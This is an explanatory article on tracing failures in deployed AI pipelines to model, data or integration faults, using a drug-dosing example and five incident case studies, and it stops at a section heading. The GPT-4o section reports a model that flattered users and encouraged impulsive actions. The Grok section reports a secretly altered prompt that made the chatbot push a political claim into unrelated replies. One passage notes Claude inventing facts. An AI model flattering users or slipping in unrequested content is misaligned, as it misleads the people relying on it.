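# Attributing failures in deployed AI pipelines to model, data or integration faults

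## The pipeline, the three kinds of fault, and one example

An AI pipeline is the chain of data sources, code, models and downstream systems that turns a request into a result. Most AI models that people rely on at work run inside one. When the result is wrong, the fault may be in the model, the data it received, or the software that connects the parts. Attribution means finding out which. It matters because each fault needs a different repair. For example, retraining a model does not help if a database sent it the wrong number.

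### From data source to action

Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, describe a small classical pipeline that predicts from New York taxi records whether a rider will tip more than 20% of the fare. Each ride is a row with 17 attributes. One step cleans the rows, another turns them into features, and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) uses the features to output a probability. A separate branch trains the forest on past rides with the same cleaning and feature code, and the true tips arrive later as feedback. The predictions can go bad without any step crashing. If one column is stale or corrupted, the forest still outputs a probability that looks like any other.

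A pipeline around a large language model has more connections between components. The harness, the software around the model, receives the request, looks up relevant documents or records (retrieval), and puts them into a template with the request and the conversation so far. The resulting text, called the rendered prompt, is all the model receives. The model's output may be an answer or a call to a tool, such as a calculator or a database query. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the tool's output to the prompt and calls the model again. Once the model gives an answer, code called a parser extracts values from the text and passes them to whatever system acts on them.

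Two studies found faults at these joints. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 software projects for AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. It traced 28.0% of the faults to mismatched data schemas, where one side of an interface sends data in a form that the other side cannot use. The sample comes from closed issues and merged code changes, so it favours faults that a programmer can fix and cannot show how often the models themselves answer wrongly. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 production incidents by the boundary between components at which the failure began. It put 24 in an integration group, including some in which a value changed type as it passed between components.

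### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of how computing systems fail and how to prevent it, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, terms that ordinary speech often uses interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one requires someone's judgment.

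A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never affect the system's output. For example, a wrong body weight in a patient's record does no harm as long as all the patient's drugs are given in fixed doses.

In a chain of components, the failure of one component is an external fault for the next. For example, if a weight feed delivers a wrong number, the feed has failed, and the wrong number is an external fault for the model downstream. An investigator who starts from the model's wrong output therefore has to work upstream, checking at each step whether the input was already wrong.

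Standards use "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error may be a human mistake and a fault is the form that mistake takes in the software, so the error comes before the fault. The order in Avižienis and colleagues (fault, error, failure) is better for tracing a single request, because "error" then names the wrong value while it is still inside the system.

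### A test for each kind of fault

An investigator can rule out a component as the source of a failure by checking that its output was right for the input it received. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) explain this with a program that computes taxes. One component works out the income, another the deductions, and another writes the tax return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the deductions component is not at fault.

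The same approach has been useful with language models. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) separated errors in extracting values from a patient's notes from errors that arose in the calculator after a correct extraction. Errors in steroid conversions came mainly from the calculator's rules, while errors in scores that call for clinical judgment, such as the HEART score for chest pain, came mainly from extraction.

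But a learned model does not fit the tax example in one respect. A single wrong tax return for a valid input proves that the program has a bug. For a learned model, as Kästner and colleagues point out, nobody has a specification that settles every input, and everyone expects some wrong predictions. What a buyer can specify is how often the model may be wrong. That gives three definitions, one of which involves a rate:

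- A data fault: a value that the pipeline read for this request differs from what its source should have delivered.
- An integration fault: each part meets its own specification, but the way the parts are joined, configured or routed makes the result wrong.
- A model fault: given correct inputs and the intended configuration, the model is wrong more often than its specification allows.

The "parts" are the data sources, the models and the downstream systems. Joins, templates and parsers connect these parts, so an ordinary bug in a parser is an integration fault. The "intended configuration" has to be the one for which somebody stated the model's error rate; otherwise the rate is meaningless.

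Integration faults can look odd because each part may work when tested separately. Kästner and colleagues describe two blog plugins, one that replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but together they can mangle the post because the smiley plugin may replace the ":]" at the end of the weather code.

### The dosing assistant

In an invented example, a hospital assistant proposes drug doses. A feed from the patient record supplies the patient's weight. A join (code that matches rows from different tables) pairs the weight with the drug's dosing rule, 1.5 mg per kg. A template writes both into a prompt, the model calculates the dose, and a parser sends the number to the ordering system.

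For a patient of 70 kg the right dose is 70 × 1.5 = 105 mg. The ordering system receives 231 mg, which is 2.2 times too much. That factor is a clue. Seventy kilograms is about 154 pounds, and 154 × 1.5 = 231, so it looks as though a weight in pounds met a rule for kilograms. The clue does not reveal where. At least three routes lead to the same number:

| Stage | Data route | Integration route | Model route |
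|---|---|---|---|
| Feed's specification | Weight in kilograms | Weight, with its unit in a second column | Weight in kilograms |
| Feed delivers | 154 | 154, lb | 70 |
| After the join | 154 | 154 | 70 |
| Weight in the prompt | 154 kg | 154 kg | 70 kg |
| Model's answer | 231 mg | 231 mg | 231 mg |

In the data route, the feed breaks its own specification and everything after it works. In the integration route, the feed correctly labels its weights as pounds, but the join drops the unit column and the template prints "kg" after whatever number arrives. The rendered prompts in these two cases are identical, and the model answers both correctly. The only way to tell the cases apart is to compare the feed's original row with its specification. A check for absurd weights would not help, since an adult can weigh 154 kg. In the model route, the first wrong value is in the model's output.

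If a pharmacist stops the order, the pipeline has still failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adopts the OECD definition of an AI incident, which requires harm, so this failure is not an incident under that definition. An event that could plausibly lead to harm is a hazard.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the mistake is common. Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, reviewed 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania and found confusion between pounds and kilograms in 300 of them. One patient received a dose of a clot-dissolving drug for 160 kg instead of 160 pounds, then bled so badly that a breathing tube was needed. Bokser (2013), in *A Weighty Mistake*, discusses a toddler who weighed 25 pounds but whose record showed 25 kg. The software calculated correctly from the recorded weight, so the child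 got 225 mg of an antibiotic per dose instead of 113 mg. This was a data fault, though no AI was involved. Bailey and colleagues also describe a case close to an integration fault, in which a nurse corrected a patient's weight from 82 kg to 68 kg, but new weights in the health record did not carry over to the pharmacy's system.

The model has become a less common source of this error. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) lists conversion in the wrong direction among the unit errors to look for in models' medical calculations, and this error leads from a weight of 70 kg to a dose of 231 mg. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) put dosing questions to free chatbots in the summer of 2025. In one answer for a 10 kg child, Claude gave a daily dose and then restated it per kilogram per hour at ten times the true figure. Newer models do much better on calculations. In *MedPhysBench*,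 Nusrat (2026) tested 12 models in October 2026 on medical physics calculations, such as radiation doses, and the best four got between 99.3% and 100% right. By the benchmark's grading, those four made nine mistakes in all, three of which were again decimal errors by a factor of ten.

### Hard cases

Suppose the model converts kilograms to pounds far too often because it learned from old charts in which clinics had mixed up their units. The hospital has a model fault, because every value that the pipeline read for this patient at deployment was correct. The hospital needs to know this because no repair to its feed will help. The developer also needs to know about the charts in order to train a better model, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which sorts failures by origin, lists problems in training data separately from failures of the model.

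A fault caused by a badly worded system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator puts before every request) is harder to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to limit the length of the model's messages. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation later showed a 3% drop with that line on two different models. This is an integration fault, because customers who called the same models directly, without the line, saw no decline. The models still met their specification, so the fault was in the configuration, although one could argue that a better model would have kept its messages short and its code good. *LIDL* (2026), a work on locating such defects, likewise counts prompt phrasing among the defects that arise between code and model.

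The dosing assistant could fail in the same way. If someone had left the instruction "convert all weights to pounds first" in the template, the prompt would give the weight as 70 kg, the model would answer 231, and the error would look like a model fault until somebody read the whole prompt.

Inputs also change with no one at fault. Shankar and Parameswaran distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when more taxi rides start near Times Square on New Year's Eve. In concept shift, the right answers themselves change, as when the same riders tip less in a recession. Neither is a data fault, since the records are true. If the hospital starts to use its assistant for premature infants and the doses go wrong, the kind of fault depends on the model's specification. If the specification covers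 infants and the error rate is now above the limit, the model is at fault. If it covers only adults, somebody routed the wrong patients to the model, which is an integration fault.

Concept shift can become a data fault when a source is supposed to be kept current. For example, the table of rules is at fault if a new guideline lowers the dose and nobody updates the table. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes a similar case, in which a model repeats outdated regulations from a stale document index, as an integration failure. Which classification is right depends on what the index was for, and the pipeline alone can't settle that if the index's owner never wrote it down.

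Sometimes the fault is a missing specification. "1.5 mg per kg" leaves open whether to use the patient's actual weight or the ideal weight for the patient's height. Bailey and colleagues found mix-ups of this kind in 38 reports, including one patient who developed kidney failure after a dose based on actual weight. If nobody has written down which weight applies, every part can meet its specification and the dose can still be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault and concede that such failures are open to dispute. Nusrat found one while grading a question that gave no factor for the shielding of a treatment room. Two of the best models used 1/4, following worked examples in the governing report, but the reference answer used 1, so the grader marked both wrong. It would be a mistake to attribute answers like these to the model or any other component.

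The last case is a single wrong answer. Suppose the hospital accepted its model on the condition that no more than one dose in 1,000 comes out wrong. One answer of 231 mg to a correct prompt is then an expected error, meaning a wrong output from a model that is still within its stated error rate. The pipeline has still failed this patient, but the investigator cannot conclude that the model is worse than the hospital knew when it bought it. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction for systems in general, where a dependability failure occurs only when service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

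The pattern of the errors can matter more than the overall rate. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) separates systematic errors, which share a cause and have a fix, from random ones, which should be judged by whether the remaining rate is tolerable. Nusrat's results include both kinds. The three decimal slips were scattered among hundreds of correct answers, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the same correction for distance in 19 of 20 calculations of one type, although it got 93.7% of the whole test right. A hospital that specified only an overall rate could miss a fault like that, so the limit should apply to each type of request. A statistical test can then assess whether a handful of wrong answers exceeds the limit.

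### Attribution and blame

Kästner and colleagues speak of assigning blame to a component, as engineers often do. The word is harmless as long as nobody takes it literally. Finding that a feed sent pounds shows where to make a repair. It doesn't settle whether the nurse who typed the weight, the vendor who sold the feed or the hospital that installed it should have prevented the harm. Avižienis and colleagues leave professional malpractice to boards of inquiry and courts, and legal responsibility depends on duties outside the pipeline. In the toddler's case, nobody disputes that a nurse typed the wrong unit, but Bokser still calls the case a "classic system error" and recommends scales that show only kilograms and software that flags an improbable weight when it is entered.

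## Five incidents and the evidence that settled their causes

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how people traced failures in deployed AI pipelines, and how easily they suspected the wrong cause at first. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that ran the pipelines, because they held the logs.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Each request passes through a program called the core proxy, which applies security checks before it fetches the page. One of these checks, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a human is to have sent the request. The model needs a list of features, the traits of a request that it uses as inputs. A database query writes this list to a "feature file" every five minutes, and Cloudflare's servers around the world load the new file.

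Cloudflare (2025) published an account on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC its engineers changed database permissions so that users could see more of the tables they already had access to. The query that generated the feature file looked up columns by table name without specifying a database, so after the change it also matched the underlying tables in a second database and returned duplicate rows. Bot Management used about 60 features and had reserved memory for at most 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed that limit.

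Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the effect depended on which one a customer was using. The new proxy could not handle a feature file that failed to load, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots began turning away real people in large numbers.

The model can't produce a zero, although the zeros on the old proxy would have looked to a site owner like a model error that suddenly classified every visitor as a bot. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores*, scores run from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human), and 0 means that Bot Management did not evaluate the request. A rule that blocks every score below 30 therefore blocks unevaluated requests as if they had been scored as bots. The dosing assistant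 would have the same problem if its parser wrote "0 mg" whenever the model failed to answer. The ordering system would receive something that looked like a dose, and only a record of whether the model had run would show that it wasn't one.

### Why the outage looked like an attack

The errors came and went because Cloudflare was rolling out the permission change gradually across a cluster of database machines. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the cluster, so the network could fail or recover every five minutes. Cloudflare calls this very unusual for an internal error. A program with a bad setting normally keeps failing until somebody fixes it, whereas hostile traffic can come in waves. The team's internal chat shows that they were worried about a recent series of large attacks by the Aisuru botnet.

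Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down too. Cloudflare hosts that page entirely outside its own network, so an internal fault should not have affected it, and some of the team wrongly concluded that someone was attacking both the page and the network.

Other symptoms also drew attention away from the feature file. The first alarms concerned Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the proxy, and the team tried to restore it until 13:05. Pages that did load were slow, partly because Cloudflare's debugging tools were using processor time to add information to the errors. The fluctuation stopped only when the whole cluster had the new permissions and every new file was bad.

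In hindsight, the fluctuation was also a clue, because an attacker has no reason to start and stop on the schedule of a database query. Plotting the errors against the arrival times of new files would probably have shown which of the two hypotheses was right.

By 13:37, 2 hours and 9 minutes after the first customer errors, the team was confident that the feature file was the trigger, although Cloudflare does not report what convinced them. It took another 47 minutes, until 14:24, to confirm this by loading an older copy of the file and seeing the service recover. Engineers sent a good file to the whole network at 14:30, which ended most of the outage, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

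Gergely Orosz argues in *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* that an hour or two of this was avoidable. He thinks the team could have found the cause much faster if the code that hit the limit had logged the error and an alert had reported the sudden rise in such errors. Outsiders had less evidence. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, observed that the error pages lacked the bot-challenge components that a working proxy adds. That fits the proxy crashing as it loaded its bot configuration, but it does not show why the proxy crashed.

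### Data fault or integration fault

Cloudflare itself has described the fault in different ways. Its repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), describes the change as an automatic update to the bot classifier, which makes it sound like a model fault. The follow-up, *Code Orange* (2026), attributes the fault to "a data file" in one passage and to code that assumed its inputs were valid in another.

For the engineers who maintain the bot module, this was a data fault, because the module read a file that differed from what its source should have delivered. The database engineers can reply that their system accurately listed the tables the account could see, and that the query did not specify a database. To them, the fault is in the query, which connects the two systems, so it is an integration fault. The integration route in the dosing example, where the join dropped the unit, is similar.

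"Integration" is the better label for the pipeline as a whole, because the bad file traces back to a database that met its specification. The label still matters for the repair, although retraining the model would not have helped in either case. Treating the failure as a data fault suggests checking each file before loading it, and Cloudflare promised to treat the files it generates as warily as files from users. If the fault is in integration, the natural repair is to correct the query and make the proxy survive a failure of the bot module. Cloudflare has since changed the system to keep the old file if it can't read the new one, and to let traffic through if it has no usable file.

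### The decline of Claude Code in March and April 2026

The trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, built up over weeks, whereas Cloudflare's outage began within minutes and had one cause. Users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". It was natural to suspect that the model had got worse. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first it could hardly distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem.

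Anthropic eventually traced the reports to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Active in 2026 | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of the newest version |

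Only the first two changes overlapped, and between 10 and 16 April none of the three was active for anyone who had installed the update. The first change did not affect users who had manually set the effort to high, and the second did not affect those who never left a session idle. Across all users, the result was a broad and inconsistent decline, which people would also expect from a worse model.

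Anthropic had lowered the reasoning effort on purpose, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model was much faster and only slightly less intelligent at medium effort. Anthropic reversed the decision after users said they preferred the slower, more careful setting. It has not published a measurement of how much of the decline this setting caused, so the evidence is mainly the users' complaints.

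### A bug that two experiments hid

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see on later turns why it made an edit. Anthropic also caches conversations, which makes follow-up requests cheaper and faster, but the cached copy expires when a session is idle. Engineers decided to delete old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour, since the system would have to reprocess the conversation anyway. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn and left only the latest block of reasoning, so the model kept working with less and less record of its reasons.

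The deletions also made later requests miss the cache. Anthropic believes this explains users' separate complaints that their usage limits ran out too quickly. If so, one bug produced what looked like both a model fault and a billing fault.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One, run only inside Anthropic, involved how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning. This happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later used two of its models to review the faulty code change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

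Engineers tested the length limit directly. The new line in the system prompt told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing before release had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (a method called ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance. But the same drop appeared on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 together with the new line, so a drop on that model alone might have been a quirk of the new model.

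### What a user's own logs could show

One user, benvanik (2026), published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote the analysis from the user's data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo.

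The audit's most useful measure is the number of files Claude read for each file it edited. This fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.8 in the following weeks and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same time, the share of edits to files Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These counts show a large change in how Claude worked for this user, and anyone with the session files can reproduce them without access to the model.

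The audit's explanation is weaker. In early March the text of Claude's reasoning disappeared from the session files, and the audit linked the drop in quality to this. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, replied that the setting only hid the reasoning from view. He suggested that Claude, when it analysed the files, had wrongly taken the missing text as a sign that no reasoning had occurred. The timing supports him on this point, because the audit estimated that Claude's reasoning had already shrunk by about 67% by late February, when the files still contained all of it.

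Cherny attributed the earlier drop to two other changes. Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think, on 9 February, and lowered its default effort in early March. Only the first change came early enough to explain a drop in February.

The audit's dates also fit poorly with Anthropic's account. The audit shows fewer reads per edit from mid-February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes, and it ends two weeks before the length limit appeared. InfoQ writes that the reported symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, which overstates the match given those dates. The user's work may also have changed. The audit's percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the good period, against about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. In the meantime, the user had gone from running at most three sessions at once to running between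 five and ten or more, across ten projects.

In another exchange, Cherny read five transcripts from a user who was still getting bad results. Anthropic's records showed that every request had asked for high effort, which ruled out the lowered default effort as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off. The user did so and reported similarly poor results.

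The three causes Anthropic identified are all integration faults, since direct use of the models was unaffected. The evidence doesn't show that these three changes explain the whole decline. Adaptive thinking, which lets a model decide how long to think, is not one of the three. If a model thinks too little when given that choice, the fault is closer to the model than to the harness.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

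The GPT-4o fault was in the model, although people first blamed the prompt. OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night.

Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI then announced that the company had launched with a system message "that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. The old one included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause, although it had appeared to be. Other observers reported that it had been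 in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt had only compensated for a change in the model, which shows that a working patch is poor evidence of where a fault lies.

The stronger evidence came from restoring the earlier model. OpenAI began the rollback on 28 April, and it took about 24 hours. Users then got more balanced answers. It is less certain why training had produced the flattery. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The second statement does not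 report retraining the model without one of the changes, which would have tested this explanation.

Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured flattery. This is a model fault, although it fits the definition only loosely. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage flattery, but without a permitted rate they can't be used to decide how much is too much.

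### Grok's altered prompt in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated questions on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites one such reply to a question about a baseball player's salary.

Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* reported that some people suspected Grok was reading a surge of posts on the subject as live data, which would put the cause in the inputs. Others suspected hallucination, which would put it in the model. CNBC obtained the same replies from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025), so one user's conversation history was an unlikely explanation.

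Reporters also asked Grok for the cause. In *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, Nolan and Smith (2025) report receiving an answer that attributed Grok's behavior to an instruction from the company. By the next morning, NBC DFW reported, Grok was denying that it was programmed to promote harmful ideologies. The first answer turned out to be close to the truth, but nobody could have known that from the answer alone, because a chatbot may be repeating an instruction in its prompt or producing a plausible story.

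xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday 15 May. According to its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had made the change. The replies had stopped within hours, but the public waited more than a day to learn why. xAI also began to publish Grok's system prompts, so that outsiders could review later changes. The account of this one rests on the company's own investigation. If it is right, this was an integration fault, because the model was following a prompt that was not part of its intended configuration.

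### LiteLLM's caching fault of July 2026

In the last incident, the fault raised customers' costs but left every answer correct. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from applications to model providers and translates between their formats. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) report in *Incident Report* that customers who used it to run Claude Code on Amazon's Bedrock service between 4 and 10 July saw their cache hit rate fall from about 90% to between 25% and 45%. Their teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold for the same use.

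The provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it reads from its cache and at least 1.25 times the normal price for text it writes there. It can reuse a stored conversation only up to the first point where the new request differs. Claude Code had begun to insert system messages, which carry instructions to the model, mid-conversation about once every three turns. The new version of LiteLLM moved each of these messages to the top of the request, so every new one changed the beginning and the provider had to reprocess the whole conversation after it.

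The prices roughly account for the bill. The hit rate is the share of input text that comes from the cache, at 0.1 times the normal price. Suppose the provider writes the rest to the cache at 1.25 times the normal price. At a hit rate of 90%, input costs an average of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215 times the normal price. At 45% the average is about 0.73, and at 25% about 0.96, so input would cost 3.4 to 4.5 times as much as before. The price of the model's output did not change, so the total bill would rise by a smaller factor, closer to the reported two to three times.

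The fault came from a patch for a different error. Older Claude models reject system messages in the middle of a conversation, and one customer had avoided the resulting errors by moving those messages to the top. LiteLLM adopted the customer's patch after single test requests succeeded. These tests could not reveal the harm because a single-turn request has no earlier conversation to read from the cache.

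A customer noticed the higher spending on 6 July and reported it on 8 July. LiteLLM's engineers reproduced the fault and found its cause the same day. They released a fix on 10 July, with tests that fail on the old code, and the customer confirmed a full recovery on 13 July. Wang and colleagues do not mention any false leads, but they had earlier wrongly believed the patch was harmless. This was an integration fault because Claude Code was sending messages that the newer models accept, but the gateway between them rearranged the request.

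### The five incidents compared

| Incident | Symptom | First wrong hypothesis | Deciding evidence | Time | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Error pages that came and went; bot scores of zero | An attack | Service recovered with an older feature file | 2 h 9 min to the right suspect, 3 h 2 min to the main repair | Integration (data, from the bot module's side) |
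| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Forgetful, less careful programming | A worse model, or normal variation in feedback | Bug traced in the code; prompt line removed in tests; direct use of the models unaffected | 47 days from the first change to the last repair | Integration, three times; part of the decline may have another cause |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery | A sentence in the system prompt | The sentence was older than the problem; the earlier model behaved better | 4 days from release to the start of the rollback | Model |
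| Grok, May 2025 | Off-topic political replies | Live posts on X, or hallucination | xAI's finding that someone had altered the prompt | Hours until the replies stopped, more than a day to an explanation | Integration |
| LiteLLM, July 2026 | Correct answers at two to three times the cost | None reported; engineers had thought the patch harmless | Cache counts, and a reproduction with real Claude Code sessions | 4 days from release to report, then the same day to the cause | Integration |

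## What a log must record to tell the faults apart

An investigator attributes a failure by comparing records, such as the prompt a company intended and the prompt the model received. The pipeline has to keep both records for each comparison. If it logs only outputs, the investigator can't make most of these comparisons.

### Which records to compare

Four records follow a request through the dosing assistant: the row from the weight feed, the rendered prompt, the model's raw output, and the order that reaches the ordering system. The comparison depends on the suspected fault:

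- for a data fault, the source row with what the source should have delivered
- for an integration fault before the model, the source row with the rendered prompt
- for a model fault, the rendered prompt with the raw output
- for an integration fault after the model, the raw output with the order

If the hospital logs only the raw output and the order, the log shows "231 mg" twice on all three routes described earlier. The matching numbers rule out the parser, but the feed, the join or the model could still be at fault. Adding the rendered prompt to the log identifies the model route, because the prompt gives the weight as 70 kg only on that route. The prompt shows 154 kg on both the data and integration routes, so the log also needs the source row to tell them apart. That row reads "154, lb" if the join dropped the unit and "154" if the feed never sent one.

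The log has to store that row as it was before the join. If it stores only the columns the pipeline used, the unit will be missing from the log for the same reason it is missing from the prompt. The log also has to store the complete prompt, because the filled-in values alone would omit a stray instruction in the template.

Even a full log can't always confirm a data fault, since 154 is also a possible weight in kilograms. To show that the row is wrong, somebody has to find the clinic's original entry or weigh the patient again. The row's key and timestamp, if logged, identify the entry to look for. One wrong answer to a correct prompt doesn't prove a model fault either, since it may be an expected error.

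### The full record

These comparisons locate the step where a value went wrong. Explaining why it went wrong, and checking that the pipeline had its intended configuration, takes more fields:

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the request, each step and the step that called it | To match a dose with the weight that led to it |
| Version of the model's weights | A provider can put a new model behind an old name |
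| Version of the prompt template and system prompt | To find unintended edits, like the one to Grok's prompt |
| Version of the harness | Claude Code's faults came with changes to its harness |
| Version of the inference software, which runs the model | It can change outputs while the weights stay the same |
| Retrieved documents as they stood | Somebody may have edited them since |
| Feature values at serving time | Recomputing them later can give different values |
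| Tool inputs and outputs | To see whether a calculator received a wrong number or returned one |
| Sampling settings, including reasoning effort | To repeat the request, and to notice a lowered setting |
| Token probabilities | To see how close the model came to another answer |
| Routing: the provider, server and model that answered | A gateway may have sent the request elsewhere |
| Cache use | A stored answer means that the model did not run; low cache use exposed LiteLLM's fault |
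| Experiment flags | Two experiments hid a bug in Claude Code |
| Status of each step, including "did not run" | Cloudflare's score of 0 looked like a prediction |

A log must record values at serving time, which are easy to neglect because the database seems to hold them already. Suppose the feed delivers a weight of 154 in the morning and a nurse corrects the record to 70 at noon. An investigator who checks that afternoon will find 70 in the database and 154 in the prompt, and may blame the join or template for an error that came from the feed.

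A language model writes its answer in tokens (short pieces of text) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the wrong answer "231" a probability of 0.97, the same prompt will probably produce the same mistake again. If the probability was 0.02, the mistake was an unlikely result of random sampling. These probabilities don't measure whether an answer is right. When a model reasons in writing first, a high probability for the final answer may only mean that the reasoning had already reached that number.

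### Tracing with OpenTelemetry

Many of these fields fit into distributed tracing, a method for following one request through many programs. A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a database query, and holds a start time, a duration, an identifier, the identifier of the span that called it, and named attributes. When one program calls another, it sends the trace's identifier so that the second program can attach its spans to the same trace. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) applies this method to messages between AI agents and labels each span with the agent and its step number.

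The chain breaks wherever a program fails to pass on the identifier. If the weight feed fills a table overnight and the assistant reads it in the morning, no message connects the two, so the feed has to write an identifier into each row.

*Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the open tracing standard OpenTelemetry, defines attributes for model calls, retrieval and tool calls. They include the temperature and other sampling settings, the seed, the number of tokens read from a cache, and the names of the requested model and the one that responded. By default, tracing software that follows the conventions does not record instructions, prompts or outputs, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional. A hospital that turned on tracing with the default settings could learn which model responded and how many tokens it used, but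 not the weight or the dose.

For production systems with large or sensitive logs, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry has not yet standardized the format of those references.

Some fields have no standard name. The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes a prompt's name but not its version. For retrieved documents, it specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score, which do not preserve the wording if somebody later edits the document. The list has an attribute for the number of reasoning tokens, but none for token probabilities or for reasoning effort, the setting that Anthropic lowered in Claude Code. Developers can add their own attributes, but other companies' tools may not recognise them. The conventions have moved to a separate repository, and TrueFoundry, a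 software vendor, describes them as still in development.

A trace also needs a span before and after any program that rewrites requests. LiteLLM's gateway rearranged the messages after the customer's application had sent them, so a trace from the customer's side alone would have shown the original order, and the request would have looked normal.

For pipelines with agents, *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) argues that a trace for diagnosis must also show which agent acted, how agents delegated work, and the outcome of any guardrails (checks that can block an action). Each run in the paper typically produced between tens and a few hundred spans.

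### Entities, activities and agents

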